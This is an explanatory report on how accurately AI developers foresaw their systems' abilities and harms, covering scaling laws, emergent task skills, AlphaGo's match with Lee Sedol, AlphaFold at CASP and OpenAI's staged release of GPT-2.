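# How well AI developers have anticipated what their own models can do

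## What developers can expect of a model, and how to score it

Engineers train a modern AI model for weeks or months on thousands of chips rather than writing it line by line, so they have to test it to learn what it can do. Before a model exists, the companies that build the largest ones, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, rely on expectations about how well it will score, which tasks it will manage, who will want it and what damage it could do. These expectations help them decide how much to spend on training, how many servers to set aside, which safeguards to build and whether to release the model. Developers stated some of these expectations in technical papers, safety policies, launch documents and interviews, which makes it possible to compare them with what the systems did, from the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 to the models of late 2026.

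Comparing a developer's expectations of a model with what the model can do takes some care, because the expectations may concern test scores or customers and may date from a year before training or the night before launch.

### How a model is made, and when its makers can form a view

A large language model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which begin at more or less random values. In the first stage the network works through a vast body of text, cut into words and fragments of words that engineers call tokens. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program checks which token really came next and shifts the parameters slightly, so that this token would have received a higher probability. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the model predicts. For a text of N tokens it is

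L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came at that position. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms; a model that gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.30. Lower is better. (Many papers use perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss: 2 and 10 in these two cases.) The product of this stage is a *base model*, which is good at continuing a text and not yet much of an assistant.

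*Post-training* turns the base model into something people can use. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers and applies *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The scores may come from human judges or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. The developer then adds a chat window, filters and perhaps tools such as a web browser, and releases the result, usually with a *system card* that reports the model's tests and risks. Several developers also publish safety policies with *capability thresholds*, levels of ability (in helping with cyberattacks, for instance) that trigger extra safeguards.

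Developers can form expectations at any point along this line, and early ones are the better test of foresight. Before training, the main tool is the *scaling law*, a curve that relates loss to computing power, data or model size. Engineers fit it to small, cheap models. It usually takes the form L ≈ a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the computing power, and a and b come from the fit. The curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and engineers can extend it to predict the loss of a model they have not yet trained. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%.

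During training, developers can watch the loss fall and try out partly trained versions. Afterwards they run *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and bring in red teams, people who attack the model to find its faults. By then they can measure what they think to test, but at launch they still have to predict everything else, including how a large number of users will behave.

Even a measurement depends on how hard the tester tries to bring out what a model can do. Testers do this with prompts, tools, computing time and further training, which are together called *elicitation*. Two teams can get quite different results from the same model, and a poor result shows only that the model can do at least that much.

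### A score, a skill, a use, a harm

Someone who claims that a company "saw it coming" could mean that it predicted a test score, a particular skill, usefulness to the public, or harm. A test score is the easiest to define precisely, since the test exists beforehand and yields a number. A particular skill, such as adding three-digit numbers or finding a flaw in a program, is harder because a model may have a skill that no benchmark covers. Usefulness to the public depends on price, design and people's habits as much as on the model. Harm usually requires somebody with bad intentions, or a failure where the consequences are serious, so a developer may be right about the model but wrong about the people around it.

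GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, shows how easily a developer can predict a model's loss but miss some of its abilities. The loss of models like GPT-3 closely followed the fitted trend, so OpenAI could know what loss to expect. But Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who went on to co-found Anthropic, later told a conference that during training the company had discovered abilities it had not anticipated, including speaking Italian and writing Python code. After release, it learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. Matuschak quotes a press report of these remarks in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*. By Amodei's account, OpenAI had no expectation about JavaScript at all, which is a different failing from making a wrong prediction and probably a more common one.

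### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues drew a general thesis from this sort of experience in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Most of them, including Amodei, worked at Anthropic. Anthropic posted the paper on 15 February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, so the developers of later models could have read its warning.

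Loss is the predictable half of the thesis. As long as developers increase model size, data and computing power together, loss falls along a power law, with only tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude. If one of the three lags, it limits the gain from the others. On average, lower loss also goes with better performance on many tasks. Ganguli and colleagues argue that large models are attractive to investors because a company can work out beforehand what a given improvement will cost.

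Performance on single tasks is unpredictable. GPT-3 versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version was right 8% of the time and the 175-billion version 80%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored below 30% at every size under 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. A family of Google models that write short programs went from 6% to 13% when its size roughly doubled, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase.

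A model's overall performance can improve smoothly even when its performance on one task jumps, because any one task is a tiny part of everything the model might write. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than a seasonal average.

Part of the abruptness may also come from the scoring. Suppose that a sum has a three-digit answer, that only a fully correct answer counts, and that errors in the digits are independent. A model that gets each digit right 21% of the time then scores just under 1%. At 43% per digit it scores 8%, and at 93% it scores 80%. These scores are close to GPT-3's published results, and they rise much more abruptly than the per-digit accuracy. The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how a test that gives no credit for near misses can hide progress until late. However, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026)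 sums up the research since as showing that the choice of metric can ease the apparent jumps or make them worse, and that extrapolating task scores remains difficult even with carefully built metrics.

A second reason abilities escape notice is that nobody tests for them. A language model accepts any input, so a skill can go unnoticed until a prompt happens to call on it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text game, had trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play, and players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues illustrated the problem with a task for which they think nobody should use language models. They gave their own models records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked them to predict who would reoffend. Accuracy rose with size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63%, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring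 program built for the purpose. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. A developer who never ran this test would not have known about the ability or the bias.

In the same models, however, the toxicity of the output, meaning rude or disrespectful language, rose smoothly with size rather than jumping. A developer who had plotted it could have predicted the increase.

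The thesis needs two qualifications. First, Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge, on what they call anecdotal evidence, that abrupt jumps occur in a minority of tasks, though they are not especially rare. Second, the evidence consists of curves drawn after the fact. A sharp bend in a curve makes it likely that a prediction would have failed, but the paper cites no forecast of GPT-3's arithmetic that turned out wrong. Anthropic's plain-language follow-up memo of September 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, states without qualification that individual capabilities cannot be predicted ahead of time, which is somewhat stronger than this evidence supports.

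Later research has mostly supported the split and made it easier to explain. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalyses models from earlier studies and finds that, in most cases, performance on a given task doesn't follow a predictable law, even when the training data and the text used to measure the loss stay the same. Some scores rise and then fall, some show no trend, and some jump suddenly. The finding applies to current practice, and better methods may change it.

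*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. If the training data stay fixed, models that reach the same loss have similar abilities, whatever their size and even with a randomised internal design. The relationship is noisy, though, and lower loss sometimes goes with weaker abilities. The result is probably of limited help in predicting what a company's next flagship model can do, since developers tend to change the data between generations.

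Post-training also makes a model's performance harder to predict from the computing power used to train it. The studies that *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews found large differences in performance among models that had used similar amounts of computing power, because post-training often draws out abilities that the base model already had. Task accuracy often follows a simple power law under controlled conditions, but commercial development doesn't take place under those conditions. A forecast made before training also covers less of a model's ability when more of that ability comes from post-training.

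### What counts as evidence of an expectation

The best evidence is a dated numerical forecast, because it fixes in advance what would count as a miss and shows the size of the miss as well as the direction. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 are the best-known example from a developer. Such forecasts are weakened by selection, since the developer chooses which quantities to forecast and, if it publishes forecast and result together, which successes to show. An accurate forecast of one quantity also does not mean the developer can forecast another. For example, a company can predict a model's loss to two decimal places and still not know whether the model will be able to add.

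A dated rating or warning comes next, such as a statement that the next model may cross a capability threshold. It gives the direction of a change in capability but rarely its size. Developers also issue many such ratings as a precaution, because they cannot rule out a danger, so a rating that turns out to be unnecessary is not quite a failed prediction.

Preparations rank third. A company that reserves servers for a launch, or releases a model without marketing it, has acted on some belief about demand. Actions that cost money are harder to fake than statements, but also harder to interpret. A company whose service fails under heavy use may have expected little demand, or may have expected high demand but been unable to get enough chips.

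Recollection after the event is the weakest of the four. Amodei's story about GPT-3 is a typical example. He told it after leaving OpenAI, a journalist reported it, and it fits the thesis of a paper he contributed to. The story may well be true, but an outsider can check only that he told it. People also remember surprises far better than events that went roughly as planned. Still, for many episodes in this field, no better evidence exists.

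### Upward and downward surprises

Once an expectation has been recorded, scoring it is simple in principle. The result is an *upward surprise* if the model did more than its developer or evaluators expected, or did it sooner, and a *downward surprise* if it did less or did it later. If a developer forecast a score of 50% by December, then 70% in December is an upward surprise, and so is 50% in March.

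A forecast and the result used to score it must refer to the same model under the same conditions. A forecast for a base model is little guide to how that model will perform after months of reinforcement learning, and a score obtained with a web browser and a large computing budget does not refute a prediction about the model without them. Better elicitation may later improve a disappointing result, whereas a success on a sound test still stands. Revisions made long after release will therefore tend to be upward, however good the developer's foresight was, and this affects any overall count.

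The surprise must also be the developers' own. When a company announces a record score, the public and most outside experts learn of it that day, while the staff who ran the test may have known for weeks and expected it for months. Astonished headlines and forecasts that were too low are therefore evidence of what the public and the forecasters expected, not what the developers did. Independent evaluators who test a model before release fall somewhere between the public and the staff, so their expectations need to be recorded separately. Occasionally a user learns of a capability before the developer does, as happened to OpenAI with the JavaScript websites, if Amodei remembered correctly.

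## AlphaGo and AlphaFold: two systems built for a known test

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google-owned DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Before the first game, DeepMind's staff, professional players and outside computer scientists had all said who they thought would win, so their expectations can be compared.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess, so a program can't search every line of play. Strong chess programs stop the search early and score the position they have reached, but nobody had found a good way to score a Go position.

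### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program with two main neural networks and a search that combines them. The team trained the policy network, which proposes moves, on 30 million positions from online games between human experts. It then predicted the expert's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. The team improved a copy of this network through reinforcement learning, by playing it against earlier versions of itself, and used the improved copy to generate another 30 million positions, each from a separate game. They trained the value network on those positions to estimate who will win.

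The search runs many simulated continuations of the game. At each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the simulations that have already gone through that move, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this particular move, and c is a constant. The program therefore starts with moves that a strong human would probably play and shifts towards those that turn out well. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick play-out to the end of the game. Finally it plays the move that the simulations visited most.

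### What DeepMind could measure beforehand

DeepMind could easily test AlphaGo's strength by having it play as many games as needed. On a single machine, it won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the best commercial programs, after giving its opponent four free moves at the start. A version that ran on many machines beat the single-machine version 77% of the time. That version also beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a formal match from 5 to 9 October 2015. Silver and colleagues note that experts had thought such a win over a professional was at least a decade away.

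In an interview about four years after the Seoul match, David Silver, who led the project, said that before the match his colleagues had bet on whether a network with no search could beat a strong amateur. The network won, which Silver found "profoundly surprising" even though he had tended to be the optimist. From then on, he regarded a win over the world's best players as inevitable. He said the team extrapolated from its own rate of progress to decide when to play Lee.

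This was hard because Fan was ranked 2 dan, while Lee was ranked 9 dan, the highest. Other programs were too weak to be informative, so DeepMind had to compare new versions of AlphaGo largely with old ones. In slides from a talk after the match, the team reported that the Seoul version won more than half its games against the October version even when it gave its opponent three or four free moves. On the same slide, the team warned that the ratings were based on self-play. A program can learn to exploit the habits of its earlier versions without improving as much against a person who doesn't share them.

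### What people expected, and the 4–1 result

Most professionals judged AlphaGo by the October games, which DeepMind had published in January. Ke Jie, a leading Chinese player, said in remarks translated for the American Go Association that he couldn't tell from the moves which side was the machine, but he still expected Lee to win. According to CTV News' *Human champion confident of beating computer in ancient Chinese game*, Lee argued that the program had not had time to improve, though in a year or two the result would be hard to guess. Jonathan Schaeffer and David Fotland, computer scientists with long experience of game programs, also picked Lee in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. In a January poll on a Go forum, 71% of votes went to Lee and 10% to a 4–1 win for AlphaGo, which was the actual result. daal reproduced the poll the following year in *Predict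 AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China*.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, thought these odds were wrong. In February he told a scientific meeting that Go players gave AlphaGo a chance of less than 5%, and that "what they don't realize is how much our system has improved", GeekWire reported. Before the match, he told Medill that DeepMind's internal tests suggested a figure other than 5%. The morning after the first game, he told Sam Byford of The Verge that DeepMind had been telling people it thought the match was 50–50. In the same interview, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, he said AlphaGo was as far along as the team had hoped, but no further than it had expected.

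Silver's recollection is more optimistic. Just before the match, he said, everyone on the team held up fingers to show how many games they thought AlphaGo would win. The answers varied widely, and he held up four. He chose four because in about one game in five AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, a misjudgement of the position that could last for tens of moves. Without one, it seemed to play far better than any human.

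These views can be compared by assuming that AlphaGo has the same chance of winning every game and that the games are independent. If it loses one game in five, as Silver estimated, it has a 94% chance of winning the match, and the most likely score is 4–1, at 41%. If every game is a coin toss, as Hassabis's figure would suggest, it wins at least four of the five games about 19% of the time. If it has a 5% chance of winning the match, it wins at least four games in about one match in 180. The result was therefore far better than the professionals expected, somewhat better than Hassabis's odds implied, and in line with Silver's estimate.

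After the match, Hassabis wrote on Google's blog that AlphaGo had won four games "to everyone's surprise, including ours". That fits a team whose guesses varied widely, but he may also have been gracious in victory. Silver's guess of 4–1 comes from memory and matches the result exactly, so I would put more weight on the February interviews. They show that DeepMind thought outsiders were underrating the program, but not that it expected to win comfortably.

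Much of the disagreement came from differences in how much people knew about AlphaGo. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, told Scientific American that she had at first assumed the challengers had no idea how strong a top player was. After hearing more about AlphaGo, she would not name a favourite. Lee Sedol also became less confident of a clean sweep after DeepMind explained the algorithm to him the day before the match, though he still expected to win, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*.

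### Move 37 and the lost game

One of the most surprising moments in Seoul was AlphaGo's 37th move in game two, which put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line, and some observers thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Hassabis put the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game.

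The formula above shows how a program that learned from human games can arrive at such a move. If P is 1 in 10,000 and the search has not yet tried the move, the second term is only 0.001 × c after 100 simulations, but 0.1 × c after a million, which may be enough to get the move tried. If the results are good, a high Q keeps the search returning to it. DeepMind had built a program that could depart from human practice, but nobody there seems to have predicted where it would. Hassabis told Byford that the staff had also been "pretty shocked" in game one, when AlphaGo invaded deep into Lee's territory. Both surprises were about how AlphaGo played, which a rating of its strength does not measure.

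Lee won game four in 180 moves, exposing a weakness in AlphaGo. He was behind when he played his 78th move, whose odds Hassabis also put at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis acknowledged in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) that AlphaGo replied with a mistake. According to his tweets in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and the estimate did not drop sharply until move 87. The search had probably spent little effort on Lee's move because the policy network rated it so unlikely.

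"We're not sure what happened yet," Hassabis said afterwards, as quoted in Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol finally beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*. Yet if Silver remembered correctly, the team had known for some time that this kind of failure happened in one game out of five. They did not know which positions would cause it, and a strong opponent looks for those positions. The staff also could not reliably recognise a delusion. In game five, Silver recalled, they were convinced that AlphaGo was misjudging the board again, and realised only in the last few moves that its evaluation had correctly put it ahead.

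### AlphaFold and the protein-structure contests

Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, looks back on move 37 as a signal that DeepMind had the techniques to start on scientific problems. One of these was protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which can take months or years to work out in a laboratory. DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shape from the amino acid sequence.

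Like Go, the problem came with a contest. Since 1994 the organisers of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, have run a blind test every two years. They hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found, or are about to find, but have not published. Research groups send in predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experiments. The main measure is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and calculate

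GDT = (p₁ + p₂ + p₄ + p₈) / 4

where p₁ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, p₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. A prediction with 50% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 77.5. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with an experiment.

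DeepMind first entered in 2018, at CASP13, and came top. In the hardest category, proteins with no known relative to serve as a template, its system made 24 highly accurate predictions out of 43, against 14 for the next-best method, according to DeepMind's *Nature* paper. Hassabis told the Guardian that December that DeepMind had not solved the problem and that this was a first step, with many ideas still to try. The team, led by John Jumper, then rebuilt the system. At CASP14 in 2020, the new version had a median GDT of 92.4 across all proteins and 87 on the hardest ones. Its typical error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next-best group.

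In 2018 Hassabis expected further progress, but his remark contained no number or deadline, so the 2020 result can't really contradict it. Moult's reaction reveals more about the field. When DeepMind announced the result, he said that after working on the problem for so long he had wondered whether anyone would ever solve it. Moult had helped design the test and had watched every round of it for 26 years.

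A simple extrapolation made in 2018 would have been more accurate than one made in 2016. The best median score on the hardest proteins rose from around 40 in 2016 to nearly 60 in 2018, and another 20-point gain would have put it at 80 in 2020, not far below the actual 87. But scores had improved little in the decade before 2016, so extending that trend would not have predicted the 2018 jump.

### Whether one agreed measure makes a system easier to anticipate

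Single-purpose systems may be easier to anticipate than general ones. Go has one criterion of success and CASP has one main score, so the developers of AlphaGo and AlphaFold knew what to test. There is no comparable list of skills to test for a language model. Engineers did not have to specify in advance that a model should have in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, whereas DeepMind built AlphaGo to play Go.

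I think a known test does help developers detect what a narrow system can do. DeepMind could tell that AlphaGo had improved within days of the improvement, and its staff had better grounds for the odds they gave than professional Go players did. The two cases give much less support to the idea that developers can forecast a narrow system's abilities before they build it. Go programmers had the same measure as DeepMind, but their forecasts were wrong by about ten years. The CASP organisers had decades of scores, which were little help until someone found a better method.

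Hassabis made a forecast about Go that failed. He told Byford in the interview that DeepMind could probably drop the human games and train AlphaGo purely by self-play, but that this would take longer, perhaps a few months, and would not make the program stronger. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. After three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to nil. The team had also redesigned the network and the search, whereas Hassabis was talking about the existing algorithm. Even so, the program's strength and speed of learning exceeded his expectations, although Go has an undisputed measure of success and his company had just mastered it.

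## GPT-2: a misuse risk that did not appear on schedule

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and declined to release it because people might misuse it. Unlike DeepMind's forecasts about Go, a game with an agreed result, OpenAI's forecast was about what strangers would do with its model.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a given opening in the same style for a page or more, and it could also summarise and translate a little without training for either task. But according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), a good sample usually took a few tries. About half the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. The model also sometimes wrote about impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

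### What OpenAI feared

OpenAI's stated worry was that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed four kinds of misuse:

- misleading news articles
- impersonation of other people online
- automated production of abusive or faked posts for social media
- automated spam and phishing, meaning messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money

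Press coverage described GPT-2 as "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in the announcement. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew other researchers could build the same thing, but hoped a delay would keep their number small at first and give people time to discuss the problem. It expected its concerns to grow over time.

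OpenAI put this warning on record at a known date and acted on it. The warning described the kinds of harm in some detail but not how much to expect or by when, so it is hard to score. OpenAI didn't hint at the timing it had in mind until nine months later, when it admitted that part of the threat was less immediate than it had thought.

### The staged release

OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 immediately. In May it adopted what it called staged release, a plan to publish larger versions one at a time and use what it learned from each to decide about the next.

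| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Code for generating text, and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on the release, and a model-sharing agreement |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | An updated report, and a stronger detector |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older articles use those figures.)

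### How convincing the text was

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers would believe news stories written by GPT-2. In their first experiments, a person picked the best samples, as someone running a small propaganda operation might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

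*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how Kreps and McCain then removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

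The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. If the rescaling was linear, 6.91 means an average of almost 3 out of 4 on each question. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited the small gap as a reason to release the full model.

Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away. None of the 600 indicated that a machine might have written the story, although some suspected fake news. One reader objected that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. The experiment covered only one news topic, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-2 would have done on others.

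Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested whether GPT-2 could be used to write extremist propaganda. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. They then had each version complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The answers mostly kept to the right ideology and quickly picked up its vocabulary, but there were lapses. The far-right version, for example, attacked Christianity for several lines before going back to attacking Islam. The study showed that an extremist group could make propaganda this way, but not that any group had done so.

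### How well software could detect it

OpenAI's first detector, which used only the words and word pairs in a text, correctly classified 88% of texts when the smallest model had written the fakes and 74% when the largest had. Guessing would have scored 50%. By November, OpenAI had a detector based on another language model, RoBERTa, that was about 95% accurate on text from the full GPT-2.

When machine-written posts are rare, most of the posts flagged by a detector with 95% accuracy can be false alarms. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them written by a machine, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine posts. It flags 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so more than four in five flagged posts are false alarms. At 99.9% accuracy, that share falls to about 9%. In August, OpenAI had said a working system would probably need 99.9% to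 99.99% accuracy.

Fine-tuning made detection harder still. The Middlebury researchers ran an existing detector, Grover, on their extremist texts, and it missed most of them. But it rarely mislabelled human writing, so even one or two flagged texts in a hundred from the same account would be grounds for suspicion.

### How quickly others could copy it

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, estimated that the computing needed to copy GPT-2 would cost about $50,000, or twice that with trial and error. He thought a successful copy would take at least a couple of months (Howard, 2019, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*).

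He was about right. By late August two master's students at Brown University, with no previous experience of language modelling, had built and released a model of the same size. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, estimated that the computing, which Google supplied, was worth about $50,000, and reported scores similar to GPT-2's on most tests of text prediction. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

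Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had tried to copy GPT-2 earlier. He announced he would publish his copy on 1 July, asked for objections and then changed his mind. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), a discussion of the episode on the forum LessWrong, the copy was weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released.

### How much misuse OpenAI found

OpenAI looked for misuse mainly by watching websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues divided the possible culprits into people with little skill, people able to build a tool such as a spam program, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers.

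The researchers found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, and a few explicit plans. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and the researchers thought press coverage had prompted much of their interest. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

In the accompanying report, Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that threats from the less skilled groups were "not as immediate as we previously thought". OpenAI had evidently expected these groups to start misusing the model sooner, although it had never published a date.

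### Which part of the forecast was wrong

In its warning, OpenAI made claims about how good GPT-2's text was and how much misuse would follow, and relied on an unstated assumption about when that misuse would happen.

The claim about quality mostly held up. OpenAI had hand-picked its published samples, but the Cornell results came from unselected text, and readers still found it fairly credible.

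The claim about the amount of misuse was too vague to be clearly wrong. There was very little visible misuse in 2019, and Solaiman and colleagues offer two explanations unrelated to how convincing GPT-2's good samples were. Getting it to produce convincing messages consistently still took a lot of human supervision, which cancels much of the labor it saves. Large platforms also catch spammers and propagandists by signs that better prose doesn't hide, such as how many accounts share an internet address or how fast someone posts.

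The mistake OpenAI conceded was about timing. In this report's terms, it was a downward surprise about people's behaviour rather than the model's ability. OpenAI seems to have assumed too quickly that because GPT-2 could write a fake news story, people would soon use it to write many.

### The case that OpenAI overreacted

Many machine-learning researchers thought so from the start, while people who work on AI policy mostly approved, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some critics questioned OpenAI's motives. Anima Anandkumar accused it of hype and spreading fear in a Twitter post that Packt Hub reproduced. Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the results early while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model, according to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big, bad text generator*.

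Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that the best defence against GPT-2 was to let everybody see what it could do. He distinguished deceptive technologies, such as photo editing, from destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, which are just as dangerous when people know about them. He thought society had coped with Photoshop because people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool.

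Zhang also thought that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. In a sample about a herd of unicorns, the animals have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. This is his weaker point, because the Cornell readers tolerated worse mistakes. Zhang also later added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples and that the right ones were much closer in quality to the published ones.

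Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that short comments were the greater danger. A company or government faking public support needs thousands of short, varied posts, and a model that contradicts itself between paragraphs can still write a post of two sentences. Fake comments sent to the US communications regulator during the net neutrality debate had been detectable because their wording was nearly identical, and a language model would vary the wording.

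### Delay, hidden misuse and later models

OpenAI's decision to hold the model back may explain why misuse did not appear in the first six months. It is a weaker explanation after August, when anyone could download the Brown copy or OpenAI's own 774-million model, whose output readers found almost as credible as the full model's. In November, OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse. But two or three months is a short time to build a spam business, and Solaiman and colleagues thought that turning such models into working tools would be slow.

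Critics said the delay also did harm. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output. Howard was sure that people would misuse the technology and that a release would make this happen sooner, but he thought secrecy would leave the public with fewer defences, and he did not know which was worse.

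Misuse may also have gone unnoticed. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Its finding is much stronger for amateurs than for state agencies. Amateurs tend to discuss their plans on public forums, so silence there is reasonable evidence that they were doing little. A state agency would not post its plans, and its output might have passed for human writing because detectors handled fine-tuned text poorly.

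Another defence is that OpenAI was partly worried about later models. In February 2019 the company wrote about large language models in general, which supports this. In August its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field needed to create examples of how to handle high-stakes research. Leahy eventually withheld his copy for a similar reason. He still stood by most of his case for releasing it, but came to think that researchers should get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous.

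If that was the purpose, the lack of much visible misuse in 2019 does not refute the forecast. But in that case, the danger from GPT-2 itself was a smaller part of the reason for withholding it than the headlines made it seem.

### False or early

In *GPT-2 five years later*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) estimated that someone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for around $20, about 2,500 times less than the Brown students' figure. Much larger models were also free to download. Willison was commenting on a retrospective by Clark, who had by then moved to Anthropic. OpenAI had correctly expected the skill and money needed to fall.

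Clark concluded that forecasts of AI risks eventually come true if they rest on a good understanding of the technology, but that "we have a poor record" of judging when, on what scale and how severely. His admission of a poor record is the more credible claim, because he was criticizing work he had taken part in. It is harder to test whether such forecasts eventually come true, since one without a deadline can always be defended as early rather than wrong.

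"Early" is a fair description of the timing, as OpenAI conceded in 2019. Cheap models give people the means to do harm, but judging the scale of the actual harm would require figures on how much spam and propaganda machines now write, how many people it reaches and whether it changes what they do. Clark's remark is a general judgement and includes no such figures. He still stood by OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments systematically monitor the spread and effects of AI, which is one way to collect them.

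## GPT-2 and GPT-3: learning a task from the prompt

The news coverage of GPT-2 was about misuse. OpenAI's technical paper on the model, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), measured how well it did tasks it had not been specifically trained to do, such as translation. Fifteen months later OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters and did some of those tasks well.

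### A prompt with three examples

Suppose someone gives a language model these four lines:

```
bread = pain
water = eau
house = maison
cheese =
```

A good enough model gives a high probability to "fromage" as the next word, because the first three lines make a French translation the most likely continuation. If the user replaces the word pairs with three sums and an unfinished fourth, the same model does arithmetic. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters, so nothing the model picks up from the examples lasts beyond the prompt.

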